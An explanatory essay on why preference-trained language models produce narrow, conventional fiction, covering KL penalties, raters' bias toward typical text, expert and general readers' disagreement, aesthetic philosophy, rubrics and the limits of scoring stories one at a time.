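Specialists disagree about the role of the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues blame it for the lost diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it shows only that any text the starting model could write keeps a probability above zero, even if that probability is one in a million. All three rely on the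 same formula, which best fits the account in *Expected Return*. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective would keep the model writing the second-best story. Slocum and colleagues identify a penalty that is too weak to prevent the loss of diversity, and that a developer can't strengthen without also holding the model back.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which was already the more likely answer before training. The runs collapsed more than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds. This is probably because dropping one of two equally common answers lowers the objective by only 0.69 times β. At β = 0.001, that is less than a thousandth of the reward for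 a correct answer, so chance during training can eliminate one of the answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture of correct answers. With a small β, it then scores higher by being correct slightly more often than by staying varied.

Their remedy raises the reward of good but rare answers by just enough to make all good answers equally probable. On open-ended chat requests, the effects were smaller than the theory suggests. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct answers per request from 4.01 to between 3.88 and 3.96, a drop within the margin of error. The remedy raised it to as much as 4.62. Yet the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with or without the remedy.

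### Raters' liking for the familiar

Equally good texts earn equal rewards, and so keep their starting odds, only if raters treat them alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters don't. Psychologists have long found that people come to like what they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to read to be truer and better. Raters with these habits would tend to choose the more conventional of two equally good answers, a tendency called typicality bias.

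Zhang and colleagues measure how conventional a text is by its log-probability under a base model. They then split the reward into the text's real merit and a bonus for being typical:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

A positive α means that raters favour the familiar. Substituting this reward into the formula for the best model turns the bonus into an extra power of the starting distribution:

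π_best(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(y) / β )

Suppose two openings are equally good, and the starting model writes the first three times as often as the second. Without the bias, the first keeps its 75% share. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, so the odds rise from 3:1 to 9:1 and the share rises to 90%. If α is 0.3 and β stays at 0.1, the exponent is 4 and the share is 99%. This would explain how a slightly overused name such as Elias could take over even if no one thought it was a better name. Raters who valued surprise would have a negative α, and training on their choices would make the two openings more equally common.

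To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

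The value 0.57 can't go directly into the exponent because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, which is several hundred times larger for a story of several hundred tokens. Their odds are easier to use. On the Llama measure, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher rating, so it won about 59% of the time. With β at 0.1, the objective raises those odds to the tenth power, which multiplies the more typical answer's probability relative to its rival's by 33.

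The same number may not apply to fiction, because HelpSteer isn't a collection of stories and a short story has no obvious equivalent of a correctness rating. Two equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or organisation. If base models assign higher probability to clear writing, part of α measures a reasonable preference for clarity.

An appendix to *Verbalized Sampling* reports a broader but weaker check on four other preference datasets. Five base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Agreement was lowest on summaries that people had compared, and GPT-4 had supplied the labels for one of the other datasets. The answers also weren't matched for correctness, so a base model could agree with the raters simply because better answers are more probable. The matched pairs from HelpSteer remain the best evidence for the bias.

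Zhang and colleagues illustrate the result with a model that tells the same joke five times, about coffee that goes to the police because it got mugged. They find that asking the model for several jokes and their probabilities restores much of the variety. This suggests that training makes the other jokes less likely but doesn't erase them.

### What more data or better raters would change

Some narrowing comes from bad luck in small samples. If readers are truly split 50/50 over two openings, 100 comparisons will still show a split of 55/45 or wider more than a third of the time. A reward model that learned the 55/45 split would lead, with β at 0.1, to a model that writes one opening 88% of the time for no reason at all. More comparisons would remove this error, but they would have less effect on the other causes:

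| Source of narrowing | Unlimited comparisons | Raters free of error and of bias towards the familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Chance results in small samples | Disappears | Shrinks |
| Low β magnifying differences in reward | Persists | Persists |
| Real differences in taste | Persists | Persists |
| Liking for the familiar | Persists | Disappears |

Even if a developer had unlimited data and knew precisely that 60% of readers prefer an opening, the model would still write it 98% of the time. More data wouldn't remove the bias toward typical text either. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a perfect reward model would reproduce this bias, because it is part of what raters prefer.

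Skobelev and colleagues contrast this with SFT, where more data does help. They prove that as a model imitates its examples more closely, the variety of its output must approach the variety of the examples. They then fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three social surveys. For three of the models, two answers from the same model initially matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. They didn't test stories, but the proof applies to any kind of text, and it helps to explain why Olmo lost so much variety at SFT. Two models wrote the examples for Olmo's Think version, so better imitation would only have brought it closer to their range.

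More careful raters could make the narrowing worse, because the labels don't record how strong a preference is. If every rater noticed that one opening was very slightly better, all of them would choose it, p would be 100%, and the Bradley–Terry model would put no upper limit on the difference between the two scores. The slightly weaker opening would then almost disappear at any value of β, including 1. Careless raters disagree about close calls, which leads the reward model to give the two openings similar scores.

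## Do readers agree on which writing is better?

Readers trained in writing agree fairly well about which of two short passages is better, while general readers agree only slightly more often than chance. The two groups can also prefer different passages from the same pair. A reward model learns what share of its raters preferred each text, so its scores depend on who those raters are.

### Two groups of readers, the same passages

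*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which both groups judged the same pairs of excerpts. Preregistered means that the researchers filed their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, and paid them $75 per excerpt. Each excerpt was at most 450 words long and imitated one of 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to write afresh. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

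Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts, and the researchers paired each one with an excerpt from a model. Three of the 28 experts judged each pair, and no expert judged a pair containing their own work. Each pair was also judged by 19 general readers from a pool of 516 college-educated people in the United States and Britain, hired through the research platform Prolific. The researchers didn't tell the readers where the excerpts came from. Readers saw only the two excerpts when judging writing quality. When judging style, they also saw the original passage and chose the closer imitation.

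The table shows the estimated share of choices that went to the AI excerpt. The last row is from a second stage, in which the researchers trained GPT-4o on each author's books.

| | Quality: experts | Quality: general readers | Style: experts | Style: general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 32% | 53% |
| Claude, prompted | 43% | 60% | 38% | 54% |
| Gemini, prompted | 19% | 50% | 17% | 46% |
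| GPT-4o, trained on the author | 58% | 70% | 74% | 80% |

Experts chose the human excerpt in about 73% of quality comparisons and 71% of style comparisons across the three prompted models. General readers were almost evenly split on style, but chose the AI excerpt in 57% of quality comparisons. General readers liked GPT-4o's writing best of the three models, while experts put it level with Gemini's in last place. Experts rated Claude much closer to the human writers, choosing its excerpts 43% of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split.

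Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, in which a value below 1 favours the human writers. The ratios for style and quality are 0.16 and 0.13 among experts, and 1.06 and 1.82 among general readers. The researchers describe the experts' figures as six- to eight-fold preferences for human text, which overstates the gap because their statistical model counts every judgement twice, once as a win for the chosen excerpt and once as a loss for the other. If the odds of choosing the AI excerpt are a, the odds of choosing the human one are 1/a, and the ratio between them is a². An odds ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the odds of choosing the AI excerpt were 0.36, or about 27 choices in 100. On style and quality, experts picked the human excerpt two and a half to three times as often as the AI one.

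The two groups differed even more in how much their members agreed with each other than in what they preferred. The usual measure of agreement is kappa (κ), which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Experts reached 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality, while general readers reached 0.10 and 0.08. On quality, two experts would therefore choose the same excerpt in at least 70% of pairs, and two general readers in about 55%.

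Careless reading may account for some of the general readers' disagreement. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but reading two full-length excerpts at 250 words a minute takes more than three and a half minutes. Random answers pull a group towards 50%, though, so carelessness can't explain why the general readers leaned towards the AI text when the experts leaned away from it.

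Readers also had to justify each choice in a few sentences, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared their reasons. General readers tended to prefer writing that flowed, seemed organised and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences. Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to general readers' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and whether an image supported the theme. They also often singled out the same phrase for praise or blame.

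These two papers largely report the same experiment. They have the same 50 authors, the same numbers of expert judges and pairs, and matching kappas for the experts, so the second paper isn't a replication of the first. It includes only 131 general readers, who may well be among the first paper's 516. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also give a higher figure for the experts' preference for human writing, 82.7% on quality, because they record the majority verdict of three experts on each pair. A two-to-one vote for the human writer therefore counts as a full win.

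### When a model learns from the author's books

For the second stage, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from the summaries. They left out the passage that the human writers had imitated. This supervised fine-tuning used published prose and no preference pairs.

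Both groups of readers now favoured the AI excerpts (last row of the table). Experts' odds ratios rose to 8.16 for style and 1.87 for quality, and general readers' rose to 16.65 and 5.42. The reversal suggests that GPT-4o could already write in ways that its usual style hid.

The experts' kappa for quality also rose, from 0.41 to 0.67, even though their choices were now more evenly divided between human and AI text. They agreed on which excerpt was better in more than 80% of pairs, sometimes preferring the human's and sometimes the model's. General readers favoured the AI excerpts more strongly, yet their kappa was only 0.12. A group's average preference for human or AI writing therefore does not reliably show how well its members agree about a particular pair.

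Fine-tuning on books made the AI writing more acceptable to both experts and general readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the two groups' preferences after fine-tuning when they had 131 general readers. With 516, the difference was clear, and general readers still favoured the AI excerpts by a wider margin than experts did.

Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81. A manuscript of that length would cost $25,000 at the rate the human writers earned. But Chakrabarty and colleagues' $81 figure covers only the raw text, not the labour of steering a model through a whole book and editing the result.

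The evidence for the reversal is narrower than it looks, because the 2,160 judgements of quality cover only 30 pieces of AI writing, one from each fine-tuned model. The researchers regenerated excerpts that left out required content or copied phrases from the original, then used GPT-4o to correct errors, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies, which may have helped the AI side. Readers favoured the AI on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but these results mostly reflect general readers, who made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author.

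The human side was also unusual because it consisted of early-career writers paid to imitate someone else's voice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that these writers may not be especially good mimics. Nobody compared the AI excerpts with the famous authors' own passages, because readers might have recognised those. Both sides worked from a summary of events, so neither had to invent a plot, and 450 words leave little room for structure. Because readers compare each story only with its rival, a pairwise test of this kind also can't penalise a model for sameness, such as writing about a lighthouse keeper every time.

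Short, blind comparisons may change how experts read. In an interview after the experiment, one expert recalled "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier text over the more distinctive one. The three models also date from 2024, so their poor results with experts are weak evidence of how current models would do with the same prompt.

### Why other studies disagree

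Earlier comparisons of human and AI fiction produced contradictory results. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that differences between readers explain much of the conflict. They combined five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes of mood. For each reader, they fitted a small statistical model to predict from these features which of two stories the reader had rated higher. An algorithm then sorted the readers into two groups by which features mattered most to the predictions, without information about the readers' training.

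One group consisted mainly of general readers, whose choices depended most on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other consisted mainly of critics and professional writers, for whom variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in sentiment mattered more. Literature students were split between the two groups.

Readers' preference for AI text varied widely across the datasets. Business students preferred it in 57.6% of cases, literature students in 23.0%, critics in one study in 13.1%, and critics and writers in another in 2.2%. The texts they compared also varied. The business students compared a small language model's film synopses with those of average writers. The critics in the third dataset compared GPT-4's writing with that of the Spanish-language novelist Patricio Pron, and the experts in the last compared early chatbots' writing with stories from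 *The New Yorker*. Readers' training and the quality of the human writing rise together across these datasets, so the percentages don't show how much each affected the preferences.

The finding that readers form two groups has a similar weakness. Each reader's model learned only from stories in that reader's dataset, so a feature could appear important only because those stories happened to differ in it. The best evidence against this explanation is that the literature students judged stories from a single set of 65 and still divided. Chakrabarty and colleagues provide a stronger test because their experts and general readers judged the same pairs. Their results support Marco and colleagues' broad claim that the verdict depends on the reader.

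General readers have liked accessible AI writing in poetry, too. In 2024 the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment that mixed poems by well-known poets, including Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, with imitations by GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to prefer the AI poems. Porter and Machery suggested that non-experts found those poems simpler and mistook the complexity of the human poems for AI incoherence.

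In March 2026, *The New York Times* ran a much larger and looser test, an online quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that it asked an AI to choose a piece of strong writing and then write its own version. The post objects that the AI, Claude, therefore selected the human passages, and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData (2026), a site about data visualisation, adds that passages this short don't need sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers.

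Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the quiz as independent confirmation of their results, but it is weak confirmation. The blogger's score was out of only five, and having 86,000 people read the same five pairs gives a precise estimate for those pairs only. Excerpts from longer works are also read without their original context, a disadvantage that paragraphs written for the quiz don't have.

The critic Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, questions whether such tests measure preference. Read argues that people want to prefer human writing, and that when excerpts are labelled, they favour the one labelled as human, even if the label is false. Without labels, they may guess which passage is human and then prefer it for that reason. Their choices would then reflect what they think AI writing sounds like. If enough readers associated em dashes with chatbots, for example, they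 would start to mark down prose they had admired a few years earlier.

This explanation fits the *Times* quiz, whose readers knew that one passage in each pair came from an AI. It fits the experiment with the 50 authors less well, because the instructions didn't present the task as a contest between people and machines. A direct test would ask the same readers which passage they prefer and which they think a person wrote, and vary the order of the two questions.

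Read also points out that these quizzes resemble the comparisons that raters make for RLHF, so chatbots have already been trained for this task. This could explain why general readers liked prompted GPT-4o, but not why they liked the fine-tuned versions even more, since the additional training consisted of imitating books and involved no comparisons. The advantage also didn't extend to expert readers, who rejected the prompted model's excerpts four times out of five.

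### How panels reach agreement

Psychologists who study creativity have relied on expert judgement for decades. In *Social Psychology of Creativity* (1982), Teresa Amabile proposed that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. In her consensual assessment technique, judges with experience in the field work separately. Each sees the pieces in a different random order and rates them relative to one another, without a shared definition of creativity. The judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether the judges are confusing creativity with neatness. Amabile tested the method in eight studies of schoolchildren and undergraduates, using visual and verbal tasks, and found that experts agreed well. Panels that use it typically reach a reliability above 0.7.

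That figure isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.41, because it describes the average rating of a whole panel. Individual quirks cancel out as judges are added. If r is the agreement between two single judges, the reliability of the average of k judges is approximately

R = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

The combined ratings of ten judges have a reliability of 0.71 even if the judges' individual ratings correlate at only 0.2. If kappa is used in place of the correlation, three of the experts judging prompted excerpts would reach 0.68 on quality. The 19 general readers assigned to each pair would reach 0.62, despite a kappa of 0.08, and 24 such readers would match the three experts. Amabile's result is therefore compatible with considerable disagreement between individual judges. Judges also agree more easily when the work varies widely in quality, as schoolchildren's does, than when two competent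 writers have worked from the same summary.

A larger panel makes a group's verdict more repeatable, but it doesn't make different groups more likely to agree. Twenty-four general readers could be as consistent as three experts and still prefer the GPT-4o excerpts that the experts rejected. Researchers using Amabile's definition have to decide who counts as an appropriate observer, and anyone who collects preference pairs for fiction makes the same decision, deliberately or not.

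### The limit on a single ranking

A reward model with one score per text must rank any two texts in the same order for everybody. Suppose 65 readers in 100 prefer story A to story B. If the model ranks A first, it matches 65 of them, and if it ranks B first, it matches 35. Over many pairs, the highest possible accuracy is

ceiling = average of max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the share of readers who prefer the first story in a pair. If readers split 65/35 on an average pair, no single ranking can match more than 65% of their individual choices. More data or a larger network would bring the model closer to 65% but never past it.

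Kappa gives a rough idea of where this ceiling lies. Two random readers make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². When chance agreement is 50% and every pair divides readers equally, this simplifies to

κ = (2p − 1)²

If every pair of texts split readers 65/35, kappa would be 0.09, which is between the 0.08 and 0.10 found for general readers judging prompted excerpts. A model predicting a single reader's choice could then be right at most 65% of the time. The experts' kappa of 0.41 on quality implies a ceiling of 82%, and the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters implies one of about 84%.

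These are upper limits. A kappa of 0.09 could also arise if readers were unanimous on 9% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would lower the ceiling to 54.5%. Researchers need many readers for every pair to tell the two situations apart, but most preference datasets have one or a few.

The ceiling applies to the choices of individual readers. If a test instead treats the majority's choice on each pair as the correct answer, a model can score 100% by always matching it, however narrow the majority. Accuracy figures for reward models are therefore hard to compare unless their labels come from similar readers and combine a similar number of votes. A model that is told who the reader is could also exceed the ceiling, because it could rank the stories differently for an expert and a general reader.

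Ordinary preference data doesn't include that information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2024), use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's training or chosen criterion. They prove that standard preference learning combines such raters' preferences by a Borda count, as in the example of the strange, sentimental and pleasant stories.

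Suppose a developer collected comparisons of human excerpts with those of prompted GPT-4o from nine general readers for every expert, without recording which readers were experts. If the readers chose as they did in the experiment, the GPT-4o excerpts would win 58% of the comparisons. With β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write either kind of excerpt, the best model under the usual RLHF objective would write the GPT-4o kind 96% of the time, although experts chose it only 19% of the time. The reward model would score the human excerpts higher only if experts supplied more than 28% of the labels.

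Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each text instead of a single number. A developer can treat a wide range as a sign that raters probably disagree about a text. The developer must still decide whether the model should write for general readers, for experts, or for each group separately.

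## Why is literary quality hard to turn into a score?

Literary quality is hard to score partly because no list of features guarantees it, and partly because a score for one text leaves out things that readers care about. Such a score can't reflect how often the model has written the same thing before or vary from reader to reader, and no amount of spending by a developer would change that. Crude checklists, short excerpts and the low commercial value of good prose are also obstacles, but they are part of current practice, and money and effort could reduce them.

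### Features and taste

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley distinguishes two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can see that a novel has many characters and is set in a manufacturing town, but it takes taste to see that the characters never come to life or that an episode strikes a false note. Sibley accepts that qualities of the second kind ultimately depend on features anyone can see, but he argues that no description of those features, however full, can prove that a work has such a quality.

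Sibley contrasts judging aesthetic qualities with calling someone intelligent. Playing chess well, mastering facts and following instructions all count towards intelligence and never against it, and with enough such evidence nobody can sensibly deny that the person is intelligent. Evidence for aesthetic qualities doesn't add up in this way. Regular metre and rhyme make one poem powerful and another monotonous, and pale colours and slender lines can make a picture delicate or insipid. Non-aesthetic features can at most rule a quality out, since a picture entirely in pale pastels can't be garish. Sibley also denies that a more precise vocabulary or a longer list of features would help, because the quality depends on one exact combination of features and a slight change may destroy it.

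A formula that awarded points for metaphors, surprises and sensory details would misjudge some writing, because a metaphor that improves one paragraph can spoil another. *Infinite midwit*, a 2026 essay from Experimental History, similarly argues that machine prose lacks something that can't be "quantified or checklisted".

A reward model learns from examples rather than from a written formula, as people do, according to Sibley. If a quality depends on the exact words, a network that takes those words as input has all the textual evidence a reader has. Sibley's argument rules out a set of rules that someone could write down and defend, but not a learned score that is usually right.

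Sibley imagines a similar case, in which a man without taste generalises from shrewd observation and often says the right thing about a picture. Sibley thinks the man is only guessing, and that a small change in the picture could upset his calculations without warning. A developer may not care whether a reward model perceives delicacy or guesses at it, but how often the guesses fail matters a great deal, particularly when training pushes a language model towards texts the reward model overrates.

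Sibley discusses words like "delicate" and "moving", and treats the overall merit of a work as a separate question. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from his argument but concludes, more sceptically than Sibley, that even a comparison between two very similar works has no rational basis, because their qualities share no common scale. If that is correct, a preference pair records only which story somebody chose. A reward model could still predict the choice, because prediction requires only that people choose in regular ways, even if their choices can't be justified.

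### Checklists

Companies that pay people to rate writing often give them criteria. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun describes some of what researchers, engineers, authors and data labellers told her for an essay in *The Atlantic*. One "Writing Evaluator" for Scale AI was instructed to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and to grade fan fiction on its factuality. Both instructions replace a question of judgement with one that is easier to answer. Three exclamation marks might suit a farce but ruin an elegy. This evaluator's account shows that such instructions exist at a large supplier of training data, though not how common they are.

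Sun thinks this obstacle may be the easiest to overcome, because laboratories could ask better experts to write the rubrics. Her main evidence is a GPT-4-era experiment, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), in which Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues asked eight teachers, students and writers of fiction and screenplays how they would measure creativity in a short story. The experts proposed 126 measures, which the researchers grouped into 14 yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ending feels natural and earned and whether the story works both on the surface and in its subtext.

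Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Twelve came from *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote another twelve from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. Three experts judged every story without knowing its source, and explained each answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that were "yes" for five of the tests, and the experts' agreement:

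| Test | *New Yorker* | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earned ending | 91.7 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 8.3 | 0.48 |
| Surface and subtext | 88.9 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| World believable to the senses | 94.4 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 0.33 |
| Original form | 63.9 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Suitably developed characters | 61.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 8.7 | 0.41 |

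Agreement on single tests was moderate, but the total number of tests a story passed correlated at 0.69 between experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as support for using the tests as a set. But the correlation depends heavily on the choice of stories. A *New Yorker* story passed 11.9 tests on average and a GPT-3.5 story 1.2. If experts' totals for stories from the same source varied by about 2.7 tests, gaps that large would produce a correlation of 0.69 even if the experts agreed only on each source's average. The experiment shows that experts can separate published fiction from the chatbot fiction of 2023, but it is weaker evidence that they could rank twelve good stories.

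Sibley's argument also applies to the tests. No test received a "yes" every time for the *New Yorker* stories, so none is a requirement for good fiction. They use terms such as "earned", "appropriate" and "sophisticated", which an expert needs taste to apply. The rubric's 14 tests focus a reader's judgement but don't replace it. Adding up the passes treats every test as equally important to every story. *Art or Artifice?* cites Hemingway's "Hills Like White Elephants" as a model of subtext, yet a strict judge could fail it on the test for balance between outward action and inner life, because it is almost entirely dialogue.

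The paper reports that the answers of all three LLMs had correlations close to zero with the experts' answers, which contradicts Sun's statement that LLM judges, like human experts, reached a high level of consensus with this rubric. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to current judges. Sun has written a personal rubric for Claude and finds Claude's comments on drafts as good as those of many human editors. But mistakes matter less in editing than in a reward model, because a writer can ignore a bad suggestion, while training uses every score.

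Better rubrics seem to help with other kinds of writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes work at Meta in which an LLM judge with a standard rubric always scored machine-written sections of scientific papers above the experts' originals. Rubrics aligned with expert writing made the judge favour the originals more often. However, the human check consisted of only 38 judgements, 18 of them by researchers rating sections of their own papers.

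### Counting rare phrases

Researchers have used n-gram novelty to measure creativity, and a program can calculate it quickly without a judge. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and a phrase has high n-gram novelty if its n-grams are rare or absent in a very large collection of text.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the measure with the opinions of 26 professional writers. The writers read passages of about 400 words, half from *New Yorker* fiction and half from language models, mostly early members of the Olmo family. They judged whether each selected phrase made sense on its own, whether it fitted its context and whether it was original. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The study collected 8,618 of these annotations.

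Rare wording was a useful clue to creativity but far from sufficient. An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty nearly doubled the odds that a writer would call a phrase creative, yet about 91% of the phrases in the top quarter for novelty were not judged creative. Phrases picked at random would have done no better, because the writers called a phrase original in only 7% of all their annotations. About a quarter of the creative phrases were less novel than average, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer admired for the emotional distance it conveys between a couple.

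Novelty of phrasing would work less well as a reward than as a clue to quality. In the human passages, unusual phrases fitted their context as often as ordinary ones. In OLMo-2's passages, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty cut the odds of a good fit by 38%. A follow-up with newer models suggested the same tendency, but its samples were too small to confirm it. One of GPT-5's phrases described "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A model rewarded for rare wording would probably produce more phrases like this.

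Resemblance to an admired author can also be a poor stand-in for literary quality. In the experiment with the 50 authors, the same group of mostly general readers chose the fine-tuned model's imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro over the human one in 94% of comparisons for style but only 49% for quality, according to *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*, an article in the Brazilian magazine *Revista Bula*.

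Learned measures offer some support for the reply to Sibley. Saakyan and colleagues scored their passages with a reward model trained to prefer experts' edits of AI text to the unedited versions. The writers were more likely to judge a phrase creative if it came from a higher-scoring passage (odds ratio 1.30), even though the reward model had been given no rule about creativity. The association is modest, and some of it may come from the model recognising human prose, since the odds of a phrase being judged creative were about twice as high in human passages as in AI ones. In a separate measure, the number of original phrases GPT-5 found in each passage predicted experts' choices between passages slightly better than an n-gram measure did.

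### One pair at a time

Comparing two complete texts avoids both checklists and counts, because a rater can choose the better one without stating any criteria. No More Marking, which sells this kind of assessment to schools, describes in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* how it first had LLMs mark student texts one at a time. The LLMs made baffling errors, so the company had them compare pairs instead. But a rater who sees only two stories can't know that the model has already written much the same story as one of them many times.

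Suppose that one model begins every story with a keeper who climbs the lighthouse stairs and finds the lamp already lit, while a second model writes a new opening each time. A developer sends both models the same 100 prompts and gives each pair of stories to a different rater, so no rater sees the repetition. Every rater values the lamp opening at 10 points and the other at 9. The first model wins all 100 comparisons without any rater making a mistake.

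Now suppose one person reads all 100 stories by each model, and an opening loses half its value every time the reader meets it again. The first model's openings are worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, or just under 20 points in total. The second model's openings are worth 900 points, about 45 times as much, even though its stories lost every comparison.

Scoring stories one at a time cannot account for readers losing interest in repetition, however the scores are adjusted. Suppose a lamp opening is worth 10 points, a rival opening is worth 9, and a second copy of either is worth half. A collection of two stories is then worth 15 points with two lamp openings, 13.5 with two rival openings, and 19 with one of each. If every opening had a fixed score, the mixed pair would have to be worth 14.25, halfway between the other two. The choice of half is arbitrary, but any loss of interest on repetition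 produces the same contradiction. Better raters and larger networks would not remove it, although a developer could avoid it by scoring several texts together.

Giving all 100 pairs to the same rater wouldn't solve the problem either. The rater would tire of the lamp and start voting against it, but an ordinary reward model receives only the prompt and one story at a time, so it would treat the changing votes as random disagreement about the same opening. If both stories in a pair contain the lamp, its effect cancels out of the difference between their scores. Preference pairs often come from a single model, so its strongest habits are the most likely to appear in both stories. In Hamilton and Mimno's collection, where half the stories mention a lighthouse, two stories drawn at random would both mention one about a quarter of the time.

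Someone who asks for a single story may well prefer a detail that also appears in many other people's stories, and has no reason to mind the repetition. It matters to people who read many stories, and it can be invisible in any one of them. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) reviews research which found that each new essay adds less variety as a collection grows, and that the decline is faster for essays by models than for essays by people. Another study found that generated stories with different wording still reused the same plot elements.

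Even literary judges may not have read enough chatbot prose to recognize its phrasing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Fall of Award-Winning Literature* discusses prize-winning stories of 2026 whose phrasing seemed instantly familiar to people who read a lot of chatbot prose. Whether AI wrote the stories is disputed, but either way, a juror who had rarely read such prose could have found the same phrases fresh.

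### What an excerpt leaves out

Some literary effects need more text than raters normally see. One of the experts behind the 14 tests wanted to know whether a story ends at the moment the whole piece has been leading to, which a rater with a 450-word excerpt can't judge. Revista Bula reports that one writer who judged the imitations of famous authors was surprised by the machine's humour and irony, but noted having judged excerpts and not a novel.

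For novels, the main obstacle is cost. A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute, so comparing two takes twelve hours and costs $240 at $20 an hour. Labeling as many pairs of novels as Fein and colleagues used for short stories would cost about $10.5 million. A large laboratory could afford that, but the dataset would be very small by its usual standards.

A similar difficulty is that raters normally read a story only once. Sibley observes that a critic who fails to convince someone may tell them to reread the work, or to read other things first and then come back to it. A developer could ask the same raters again a month later, and might learn which stories they still liked after the first impression had faded.

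The reader's own life is harder to account for. Sibley's critic may also suspect that the other person lacks some experience. A story about the death of a parent can leave someone unmoved at twenty and devastate them at fifty. An ordinary reward model would give the story the same score both times because the words haven't changed. Adding facts about the reader would help only as far as the developer knew which parts of the reader's life mattered.

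### What developers have reason to improve

Lambert, who has spent years training language models, attributes their prose to commercial choices as well as the difficulty of measuring style. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay for his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that preference training balances style against helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims. Style is harder to measure than most of these, so developers are less likely to optimise it. Developers also design a few predictable personalities for an average user, although users disagree about what good writing is.

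Good prose often takes longer to absorb, while most people who use ChatGPT want information quickly. Speed also affects the preference data, because companies often pay raters for each item they complete, which gives raters a financial reason to move on from a rich or complicated answer. Models also learn to avoid strong opinions on sensitive subjects, but Lambert believes the best writing expresses a clear view. He admits that literary prose would make models worse for most of his own purposes.

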